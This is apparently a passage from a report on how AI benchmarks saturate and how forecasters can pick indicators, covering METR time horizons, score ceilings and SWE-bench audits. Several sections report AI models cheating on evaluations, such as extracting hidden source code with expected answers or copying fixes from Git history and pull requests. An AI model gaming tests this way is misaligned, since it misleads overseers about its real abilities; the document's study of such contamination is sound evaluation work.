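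By early 2026, METR had too few hard tasks to measure the best models precisely. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Understanding AI, the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could hardly put an upper limit on its ability. The estimate for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, was about five hours, but its interval also included 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that it had become really hard to tell different levels of capability apart in this range. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

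METR had already tried to address the problem in January, when METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a human at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 tasks had times measured on people, and the rest had estimated times. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated.

Changing the tasks also changed METR's estimates for existing models. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. The answer to a question about whether GPT-5 had passed three hours would have switched from no to yes without any change in the model. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR considered the new set an improvement and accepted that it measured a slightly different quantity. That is a reasonable choice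 for a research group, but it is awkward for forecasters whose questions are still open.

As fewer tasks were hard enough to test new models, the results depended more on the statistical method. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raise the 80% time horizons by up to 100%. The choice of tasks added more uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

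The growth rate of METR's time horizons has held up better than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that remains untested.

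Even when the doubling time is stable, some doublings can require a larger gain in ability than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve relating how long tasks take humans to how difficult they are for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in time horizon may have come from crossing this flat stretch, and forecasters who extrapolate from those years should allow for that.

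METR published a new version on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the new set has much longer tasks, and models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times are again estimates, so the indicator covers longer tasks but depends more on judgment about how long the work would take.

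### Why some benchmarks last longer

*The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper by Esposito and Zhang (2026), offers a simple model of how a fixed benchmark wears out. A task helps to separate the best models only if its difficulty is close to what they can do. If all of them pass it, or all of them fail it, it contributes nothing to the ranking. In the model, a task's power to discriminate is

φ(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*),

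where *θ* is the task's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *z* runs from 0 to 1 with how far developers or models already know the task. The function φ is highest when *θ* equals *c* and falls away on both sides. As *c* rises, more of the tasks become too easy, and the ranking depends on a shrinking group of hard ones.

Suppose five models all pass 380 of a benchmark's 500 tasks and all fail another 60. Only the remaining 60 tasks affect the ranking, so a few faulty ones can change which model comes first. Esposito and Zhang also argue that replacing hard tasks gets more expensive as models improve, because fewer people can write them. That seems likely, but they assume it in their own model, and their evidence on experts' pay comes from a company that supplies such experts.

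Akhtar and colleagues looked for patterns in 60 real benchmarks. To choose them, they started with 190 that appeared in reports from major AI developers, kept those in regular use and added others to fill gaps. For each of the 60, they recorded 14 properties, including its age, its size, who wrote the tasks and what form the answers take. They then compared these properties with the saturation index *S* = exp(−*R*²), calculated as for FixScore.

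The index was at least 0.7, a level classed as high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of them. Saturation was only somewhat less common among newer benchmarks: 42.9% of those released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend wasn't statistically significant by itself. In a regression that considered the properties together, age and the number of tasks were the most consistent predictors.

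The age result probably understates how quickly benchmarks stop being informative. Akhtar and colleagues included only benchmarks with reasonably current leaderboards, so some that saturated and fell out of use will be missing. They also took only one snapshot of each benchmark, so their data can't show how many months a typical one lasts.

The size result is partly built into the formula. Adding tasks reduces the standard error, which raises *R* and lowers *S* even if the scores stay the same. This reflects a real advantage, since a larger test can detect smaller differences, but the extra tasks have to be hard enough. If a developer adds 1,000 easy tasks that every top model passes, the gap between the scores shrinks faster than its standard error and the index gets worse, in line with Esposito and Zhang's model.

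Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and a few, such as the puzzle set ARC-AGI, remained unsaturated after years of use. The evidence is tentative because crowdsourced benchmarks tend to be older, but it fits what happened to SWE-bench Verified and Pro, whose tasks come from code that people wrote for other purposes. When OpenAI retracted its recommendation of Pro, it called for benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically to test models.

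Other features that might seem to protect against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, and those that generate questions from templates did about as well as those that don't. Private test sets showed no clear benefit, though the sample had only four. Multilingual benchmarks seemed more durable, mostly because they were 16 months younger on average.

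### A worked example of the saturation index

The count of 29 depends heavily on one setting. Suppose that the best model on a 500-task benchmark scores 81% and the fifth-best scores 77%. Akhtar and colleagues treat the benchmark as if it had √500, or about 22.4, tasks. The standard error of the gap is then

√((0.81 × 0.19 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 22.4) = 0.122,

or 12.2 percentage points. The gap is 4 points, so *R* is 0.33 and *S* is 0.90, at the border between high and very high saturation. With all 500 tasks counted, the standard error is 2.6 points, *R* is 1.55 and *S* is 0.09, which they call low. The same scores on the same tasks can therefore make a benchmark look nearly useless or mostly healthy.

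Counting all *n* tasks multiplies *R*² by √*n*. For the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, Akhtar and colleagues report an index of 0.77 on 1,000 tasks. Counting every task would lower that to about 0.0003, the bottom of the scale. Across their whole sample, only 18.3% of benchmarks stay in the same category after this change, but the order from most to least saturated remains similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Their finding that some benchmarks are more saturated than others is therefore much more robust than their finding that nearly half are saturated, a share that counting all the tasks can only lower.

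Even at an index of 0.09, the 4-point gap between the first and fifth models is less than twice the standard error of 2.6, so it isn't significant by the usual test, which Akhtar and colleagues also describe. Under their formula, the gap becomes significant only when *S* falls to about 0.02. A forecaster who has each task's results can do better than either calculation by counting the tasks that one model passes and the other fails, which removes the noise from tasks on which both models do the same.

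The index also doesn't reflect how high the scores are, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. The index would be just as high if the top models scored 23% and 19%.

### What forecasters predicted for 2025

The best record of how well people can predict these indicators comes from Binksmith and colleagues' survey of 421 forecasters, which the forecasting site AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less, and half expected AI to outdo humans at every task by 2030. They forecast results on RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (cybersecurity contests), OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), as well as the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. For each answer, some also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the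 outcome.

| Indicator | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |

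The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, though the FrontierMath result was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a score of about 24%, partway through the survey. Forecasts made before the announcement were much too low, and those made afterward were somewhat too high. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it, so the share of ranges in the table may be based on the older figure.

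SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Some respondents pointed out that developers tuned their models for it, and others that scores usually climb quickly past the middle of the scale. Epoch AI thought these arguments were sound and was puzzled that scores had stopped near 80%. It doubted that flawed tasks were responsible because it estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks had errors. OpenAI's audit two months after the forecasts closed out found more flawed tasks than that, which makes them a likelier explanation than Epoch AI thought.

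Other forecasters made the same mistake. The "AI 2027" scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. In the AI Digest survey, Cotra's forecasts were also too high on almost every benchmark and far too low on revenue. This is the opposite of the common belief that people underestimate benchmarks and overestimate practical use.

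Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would give $21.8 billion from the correct starting figure, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion. In proportional terms, the old figure explains about half of the error. The rest came from forecasters underestimating growth, since revenue grew about 4.8 times in a year.

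The last column of the table is only a rough check on whether people were overconfident. Each question had the same outcome for all respondents, so one surprise could make many of their ranges wrong at once. Even so, 57.7% for revenue is far below 80%, and much of the gap probably comes from the outdated starting figure.

### Easy to forecast isn't the same as informative

On SWE-bench Verified, 87.0% of respondents' ranges contained the outcome, slightly more than should have. In February, less than two months after the forecast date, OpenAI concluded that further gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software development. Respondents had predicted the score well, but it had largely stopped tracking what most of them wanted to know.

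A result is more informative when people who disagree about the target outcome expected different results. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to a fast view, in which AI automates coding by 2028, and a slow view, in which this takes until at least 2035. The best score on some benchmark has a 90% chance of passing 85% next year under the fast view and an 80% chance under the slow view. If the score passes 85%, the probability of the fast view rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. A miss would lower it to 33%, but a miss is unlikely under both views.

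Now suppose the question is whether coding uplift will exceed 5x, and the chance is 60% under the fast view and 10% under the slow view. A yes raises the probability of the fast view to 86%, and a no lowers it to 31%. The forecaster is less sure of the answer in advance and will learn much more from it.

The 2025 benchmarks were closer to the first kind of question. The AI Futures Project observed that forecasters were about right on these benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. Respondents with later dates were just as accurate, so good benchmark forecasts are little reason to prefer 2030, although they would "naively" suggest that it was on track.

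A surprising result isn't necessarily informative either. Many respondents forecast Cybench scores that were too low because they expected developers to avoid publishing high scores that would draw attention to their models' hacking ability. Some of the surprise at the high scores was therefore about what companies were willing to report. Half of the error in the revenue forecasts came from the old starting figure and revealed nothing about AI, but the other half was evidence that customers were finding the models useful faster than people on either side had expected.

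A forecaster can check for this before adopting an indicator by asking a few people who disagree about the target outcome what value they expect the indicator to have on the date in question. If their answers are nearly the same, the result is unlikely to change anyone's mind, even if they can predict it accurately.

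## Measure the room left above today's scores

An indicator that passes that check can still saturate before the question closes. The room left is the distance from the best score to the score ceiling, the highest score that sound work can reach after allowing for broken tasks. Measuring to 100% overstates the room, because some benchmark tasks reject correct solutions. A forecaster can estimate the ceiling before setting a threshold.

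### How to estimate a score ceiling

The method has four steps:

1. List the tasks that the best models fail, since broken tasks tend to collect there.
2. Draw a random sample from the list.
3. Have several experienced engineers compare each task's prompt with its tests, and judge whether good work based on the prompt would pass.
4. Apply the broken share to the whole list and subtract that many tasks from the benchmark's total.

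Suppose the best model passes 240 of FixScore's 400 tasks and fails 160. Engineers examine 40 of the failures and find that 16, or 40%, are broken. Applying that rate to all 160 failures implies about 64 broken tasks on the whole list, so the ceiling is (400 − 64) / 400, or 84%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 89%. Asking whether the best score will pass 75% is therefore fairly safe, but sound work probably can't reach a threshold of 90%.

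This can still overestimate the ceiling, because a model sometimes passes a broken task by luck, which keeps the task off the list. Checking a few dozen passes as well gives some idea of how often this happens.

OpenAI carried out large audits of this type on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. In the Pro audit, OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests insist on a detail that the prompt doesn't mention. A Verified task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. A model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails.
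- Underspecified prompts leave out behavior that the tests check. In a Verified task from the mathematics library SymPy, the human fix dealt with three reported bugs and the tests cover all three, but the prompt describes only one.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. If the tests for the Django login task tried only a missing username, a model that forgot about missing passwords would still pass.
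- Misleading prompts point the model toward the wrong behavior or contradict the tests.

Low-coverage tests need separate treatment in the calculation. A complete fix passes them too, so they inflate scores without lowering the ceiling.

### SWE-bench Verified had almost no room left

For the Verified audit, OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. They judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) to be flawed. Of these, 49 had overly strict tests, 26 had tests for behavior missing from the description, and seven had other faults. If no sound solution can pass any of the 82, the ceiling is (500 − 82) / 500, or about 84%.

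The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left less than three points of room. With 500 tasks, a rival would have needed to lead by nearly five points for the gap to be unlikely to be chance, so even a model that passed every sound task and no others would not have been clearly ahead.

For example, the Metaculus question about when models will reach 90% on Verified uses a threshold above this ceiling. A model scoring 90% would pass 450 tasks, including at least 32 that OpenAI's reviewers judged flawed.

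Other evidence suggests a higher ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of Verified's tasks contain errors, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%. At least one model has solved 87% of the tasks, or 435, which is 17 more than OpenAI's audit left as sound. OpenAI called the flawed tasks extremely difficult or impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, though in at least one case the model had memorized a detail from the project's release notes.

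The two estimates are closer than they look if GPT-5.2's 31 tasks are all among the 82, because the other 51 then make up about 10% of the benchmark, the top of Epoch AI's range. The lower figure may be closer to the number of tasks that no model can pass, and the higher one to the number that reject some sound solutions. A ceiling of around 90% is therefore better for predicting the top score. For treating the score as evidence of coding ability, 84% is better, because passes on the flawed tasks depend partly on guessing or memory.

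Passes on flawed tasks can also make the room for improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose a model scores 80.9%, with 404 passes, and 31 of these are on flawed tasks. It has passed 373 of the 418 sound tasks and has 45 left, rather than the 14 found by subtracting 404 from 418. If the results for each task are public, dropping the flawed tasks and recalculating every model's score is better than comparing the old scores with a ceiling.

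### On SWE-Bench Pro the best score was above the ceiling

The Pro audit started with an automated filter, which flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and searched the code, and a researcher made the final judgment. In the other, five engineers examined each task. OpenAI reports that the agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. The table compares the resulting ceilings with the one for Verified.

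| | Verified | Pro, agent-assisted review | Pro, engineers' review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Judged broken | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Score ceiling | 84% | 73% | 66% |
| Best score at the time | 80.9% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Minimum passes on broken tasks | 0 | 56 | 105 |

The last row comes from subtraction. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but the agent-assisted review left only 531 sound tasks, so at least 56 passes were on broken tasks. With the engineers' count, the minimum is 105.

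Lenient tests explain some of these passes. The agent-assisted review found low-coverage tests in 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks, and the engineers found them in 9.4%, or about 69. Counting these tasks as passable raises the two ceilings to 77% and 75%. The ceilings are then close, which suggests that the reviews differed mainly over lenient tests. But the best score is still above both, leaving at least 26 or 36 passes, respectively, that need another explanation. The true numbers are probably higher, since engineers often found several faults in one task and some of the tasks added back may also reject correct work.

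A model can pass an unfair test by guessing. If similar functions in a codebase all have names starting with "get", a model may well choose the name the tests require. A model may also reproduce the original fix from its training data, though OpenAI found less contamination in Pro than in Verified. The reviewers may also be wrong about some tasks, because it is a matter of opinion whether an engineer could reasonably infer an unstated requirement.

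A score above the ceiling means that either the audit is wrong or part of the score comes from something other than sound work. Two models at 75% and 80% might be equally good programmers, but one might be better at guessing what the tests require. The same problem can affect scores below the ceiling, as GPT-5.2's 31 passes show.

The audit could also have missed broken tasks, since nobody looked closely at the 445 that the filter didn't flag. Such audits are getting easier, however. OpenAI notes that models can now inspect prompts, tests and patches in much greater depth. A forecaster who can't hire engineers could use agents for a first pass, though OpenAI's agent-assisted review found 49 fewer broken tasks than the engineers did.

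### Much longer tasks

A simple way to leave room above today's scores is to set tasks that take a person weeks. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent must rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. *ProgramBench*, which Meta released in May 2026, is based on the same idea. In both, the agent can run the original program and read its documentation but has no internet access, and hidden tests compare the new program's behavior with the original's.

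| | MirrorCode leaderboard | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 15, each rebuilt in two programming languages | 200 |
| Largest examples | Programs that Epoch AI thinks would take an engineer months | FFmpeg, SQLite and the PHP interpreter |
| Limit per attempt | 7 days and 10 billion tokens | 6 hours and 1,000 steps |
| Rule for a full solve | Every test must pass | Every test must pass |

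The full MirrorCode set has 25 programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters and cryptography tools. The agent gets some example tests and can score its work on them as it goes. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests, so an agent that only memorizes the right outputs will fail. Epoch AI also scores the finished work on a separate machine that doesn't contain the original program. When Epoch AI explicitly told an agent to cheat, the agent didn't succeed.

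When the benchmark came out in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, and every model failed the most complex tasks. Epoch AI estimates that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% (Import AI, 2026). At that rate of 26 points a year, models would gain the remaining 44 points in about 20 months. It will probably happen sooner, since scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose by about seven points a month.

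Cost is a serious limitation. Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. One attempt at a larger program took 19 days and cost $2,600. The leaderboard requires three attempts at each of 30 tasks, so testing one model would cost about $23,000 at gotree's cost per attempt, or $234,000 at the larger program's. Many older coding benchmarks cost only $1 to $10 per task.

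Because of the cost, MirrorCode has few tasks, which makes its scores noisy. With 15 programs, the standard error of a score near 50% could be as high as 13 points. MirrorCode may therefore have plenty of room for higher scores and still be unable to rank two models of similar ability.

The limits on time and spending also affect the score. The leaderboard's seven-day limit would have stopped the 19-day attempt less than halfway through. Epoch AI's paper set no time limit and used more programs and languages, so its scores aren't comparable with the leaderboard's. Anyone writing a forecasting question about MirrorCode has to specify the version.

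Another limitation is that the programs are mostly open source, so models have probably seen the originals in training. Epoch AI thinks memorization didn't dominate the results, partly because models failed to rebuild some programs they showed signs of having memorized.

ProgramBench started with much lower scores. According to a summary on daily.dev, none of the first nine models fully solved any of the 200 tasks. By May 11, GPT-5.5 led the *ProgramBench* leaderboard with 0.5%, or one task. A full run could take up to 1,200 hours of agent time, though many tasks can run in parallel.

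That nominally leaves 99.5 points of room, but nine models tied at zero are as hard to tell apart as nine tied at the ceiling. A score near zero can also mean that the tasks are unfair or the limits too tight. The six-hour limit is short for a program the size of FFmpeg, and Epoch AI's 14-hour gotree run would have exceeded it. The time limit may explain part of the difference from MirrorCode, as may the larger programs here and the example tests that MirrorCode provides. A forecaster should want some evidence that the tasks are possible, such as a human solution or at least a few solutions from a model with a larger budget.

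Benchmarks with longer tasks still need an estimated ceiling. An AI agent wrote ProgramBench's tests, and Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes an audit that found duplicated tests, poor environments, unfairness and openings for cheating. Vetto, which builds benchmark tasks, released 50 of its own with stricter checks. It has a commercial interest in finding fault with the original, but its complaints are similar to OpenAI's about Verified and Pro.

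### Partial credit

Partial credit makes differences between models easier to see when they fully solve few or no tasks. On the May leaderboard, GPT-5.5 fully solved only one of ProgramBench's tasks (0.5%) but passed at least 95% of the tests on 27 of them (13.5%). None of the first nine models had fully solved a task, and the best of them had passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks.

An all-or-nothing rule can also make progress look sudden. Suppose a program has 1,000 tests and a model passes each one independently with the same probability. At 99% per test, the chance of passing all 1,000 is about 0.004%. At 99.9% it is 37%, and at 99.99% it is 90%. Real tests aren't independent, since one bug often breaks many of them, so the actual rise would be less steep. Even so, models may be improving steadily while the score stays near zero for a year, and a forecaster who extrapolates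 the flat line could be badly wrong.

The rule can also lower the ceiling, because a single unfair test can fail the whole task. On gotree, the best attempts passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed on an edge case in a command for editing dates. Epoch AI considers this near-perfect, but it counts as a failure under the rule. With partial credit, these attempts would have scored 99.95% on the task.

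The main weakness of partial credit is that tests vary in difficulty. If 700 of a program's 1,000 tests check help messages and simple options, a model can earn 70% without building what people use the program for. Duplicate tests have a similar effect because they reward the same behavior several times. Vetto lists both among the problems it tried to remove.

Partial credit therefore adds room mostly at the bottom of the scale. It is useful for tracking progress while full solves are rare, but forecasters usually care more about the share of tasks a model completes, because a program that passes 95% of its tests could still be unusable. Reporting both numbers, as ProgramBench does, is better than reporting either alone.

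### Scales without a fixed top

Time horizon has no maximum, but METR's old tasks couldn't measure it reliably above 16 hours. Near that limit, the number can mean little. For example, METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected cheating more often with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had run on its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

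METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting the attempts with cheating as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because METR then had no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. With more long tasks that the model attempted without cheating, the choice of how to count cheating would have mattered less.

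Broken tasks also limit time horizons. If 10% of the tasks at every length reject all solutions, a model has to pass 89% of the sound tasks to reach an overall success rate of 80%. If the broken share is 16%, as OpenAI's audit implies for Verified, the model has to pass about 95%. If the share is above 20%, nobody could measure an 80% time horizon. In a January note, METR (2026) applied similar reasoning to a 99% time horizon, which would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each range of lengths to measure, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If faulty tasks capped every model's success rate at 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

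Rankings of models by time horizon are more reliable than the horizon estimates themselves. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complains that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though the second model came out 15 months later and is obviously more capable. A reply to the post, apparently by METR staff, points out that much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same for every model. If the tasks are easy for their length, every model's horizon is too high, but the order hardly changes. It is therefore safer to ask which of two models has the longer horizon than whether a model will pass 20 hours.

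The best model may also never get a published estimate. METR runs each model six times on every task, about 1,000 runs in all, and usually needs at least one to two weeks to run and check them. It publishes only estimates it is confident in. After its May update, it still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A question that resolves on the highest published value could give a misleadingly low answer for this reason alone.

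The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November have restored some room. If they allow reliable measurement up to a working month, or 160 hours, today's time horizon of one working week can double twice before reaching the limit, which would take about seven months at the current rate. Reaching a limit of three working months would take about 13 months. A forecaster who wants to use time horizon for a question that closes in 2028 is therefore assuming that METR will extend the task set again.

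Extending METR's task suite gets more expensive each time. Suppose METR wanted 30 tasks of 160 hours each, with three experts attempting every task at $100 an hour. Measuring the human times alone would take 14,400 hours of work and cost about $1.4 million. Estimating the times, as METR mostly did in November, is much cheaper but less reliable.

Harder tasks don't have to be longer, though. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, describes tasks in METR's November update that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Scores on tasks like these have room to rise, but a program can't mark a newly designed evaluation, so researchers have to spend time scoring each new model's work.

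## Decide who can see the tasks and how often they change

A benchmark that leaves room for higher scores is useful only if better coding is what raises them. Scores can also rise because a model trained on the tasks or found the published fix during the test, because its developer trained it narrowly for the format, or because someone reported only the best results. Benchmark owners can prevent some of these problems by hiding the tasks or replacing them regularly. Neither measure prevents all four, and hidden tasks are harder for outsiders to check.

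### Raising a score without better coding

When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it checked whether models had memorized the tasks. It had GPT-5 question the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out details. GPT-5 could see the human-written fix, so a judge model checked that it hadn't revealed too much in the most serious cases. All three models reproduced the fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 recalled the fix to the Django login task described earlier, including the line that checks for a missing username or password. Gemini reproduced the description and fix of another Django task, with the right line numbers, when given only the task's ID.

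OpenAI published examples of memorization but no count, so outsiders can't work out how many points it added to scores. OpenAI did find that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen. The same method found less evidence of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model could reproduce a whole fix word for word.

A model can sometimes look up a fix instead of memorizing it. Programmers use a tool called Git to store every version of a codebase, and a task built from an old bug may include later versions that contain the fix. According to Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, a user reported in March 2026 that SWE-Bench Pro's test environments had this flaw. The user ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 tasks, and it exploited the history on 21% of them. It would probably have solved some of these anyway, so the flaw likely raised its score by less than 21 points.

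Agents with internet access can also find the corrected code online. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, collected examples of both kinds of lookup for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It then hid the history and blocked GitHub's main addresses, but warned that stronger models may find other ways to cheat. Epoch AI similarly deletes the later history and cuts off network access on Verified.

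Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, replaced Pro with the DeepSWE benchmark in its coding index in June because some models had copied solutions from the history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex tool then rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. The two benchmarks differ in other ways too, so copying may not explain the whole change.

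Narrow training for a format is harder to document because it leaves no copied text behind. The best hint comes from CAIS's results on Pro, which varied with the scaffold. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, scored 52.1% in Codex and 37.4% with a plain command line, while the full-size GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% and 50.5%. The small model therefore trailed by about 3 points in Codex and 13 with the command line. Perhaps OpenAI trained its models to work in Codex and the small one learned habits that don't transfer. But Codex may also be a better tool, and small models may need more help.

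Selective reporting can raise a score without any change to the model. If a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five runs will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Direct evidence is rare because the other runs stay unpublished. Morph describes one exception, a submission to Pro's public leaderboard that solved 570 of the 731 tasks (78%). The submitter could have said nothing but asked for the score to be withheld, explaining that seven of the patches came after failures on the same tasks and that 371 results contained traces of later code or public tests.

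Developers also tend to report higher scores for their own models than outside testers do. GPT-5.2 Codex reportedly scored 56.4% on Pro with OpenAI's own scaffold, but 41.0% in tests by Scale AI, which owns the benchmark. Much of this gap could come from better scaffolding, which is legitimate, but a forecaster who mixes the two kinds of score will see progress that didn't happen.

### What each design protects against

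| Design | Training on the tasks | Finding the fix during the test | Training for the format | Reporting only the best results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public and fixed (SWE-bench Verified) | Possible | Possible unless the tester removes the history and network access | Possible | Possible, but outsiders can rerun the test |
| Public and renewed by date (LiveCodeBench, SWE-rebench) | Blocked for tasks newer than the model's training data | Possible without the same precautions | Possible | Possible, but outsiders can rerun the test |
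| Held out by a third party (858 of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks) | Harder, but the underlying code is public | Possible without the same precautions | Possible if similar tasks are public | Blocked if the owner runs every test and publishes every result |
| Private company code (276 of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, Real-SWE) | Blocked until the tasks leak | Blocked online, but the fix may remain in the history | Possible if similar tasks are public | Blocked if the owner runs every test and publishes every result |

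LiveCodeBench collects new problems from programming contests, and SWE-rebench collects new issues from GitHub. Both record when each task appeared, so a tester can score a model only on tasks published after its training data ends. This protection weakens as new models are released, because a task from March is safe for a model whose data ends in February but not for one trained the following summer. A fair comparison that includes the newest model has to use the newest tasks, and there may not be many. If only 50 qualify, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 7 percentage points.

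Renewing the tasks can also cause drift. Suppose the same model scores 40% on the spring tasks and 34% on the autumn ones because the autumn tasks are harder. A new model that scores 40% in autumn would then seem to show no progress, although it is better than the old one. The owner can correct for this by running some older models on each new batch, as long as their developers still offer them.

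Another option is to commission tasks that never had a public fix. DeepSWE has 113 of these, typically one per codebase, according to an AI Engineer account of a talk by its maker, Datacurve. At release, models have no public solutions to memorize or look up. If the owner publishes the solutions, though, the protection lasts only until models are next trained.

Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes three levels of access to its tasks. Anyone can see the 731 public tasks, Scale keeps 858 held-out tasks for its own analysis, and the other 276 come from the private code of 18 startups. The held-out tasks come from public codebases, so a model may have trained on the code and the fix even if its developer doesn't know which fixes Scale will test. Scale chose code with copyleft licenses, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their code too, because it hoped developers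 would avoid training on it. The licenses can at most deter developers, and OpenAI found some contamination in the public tasks, which have the same kind of license.

Using private code doesn't by itself stop agents from looking up solutions either. The software company Superconductor tested agents on work its engineers had already done in its own codebase. One agent searched the company's pull requests, found the original change and copied it. Other agents found the solution in the Git history. The company noticed only because one answer looked suspiciously close to the original.

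A benchmark can also allow lookups but penalize copying. Artificial Analysis now uses FrontierCode 2.0, a set of 132 unreleased tasks from the coding company Cognition that are based on open-source projects. Agents have internet access, but Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives zero to any attempt that looked up the original solution. A rule-based scanner and an AI judge check the agent's record of its work. Allowing internet access is closer to how engineers work, but the score then depends on how accurately the checks detect copying.

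### Public and private scores compared

When Scale released Pro in 2025, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. The table shows the scores Morph recorded in September 2026 for four newer models that Scale tested with the same scaffold on both sets.

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 points |
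| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 points |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 points |
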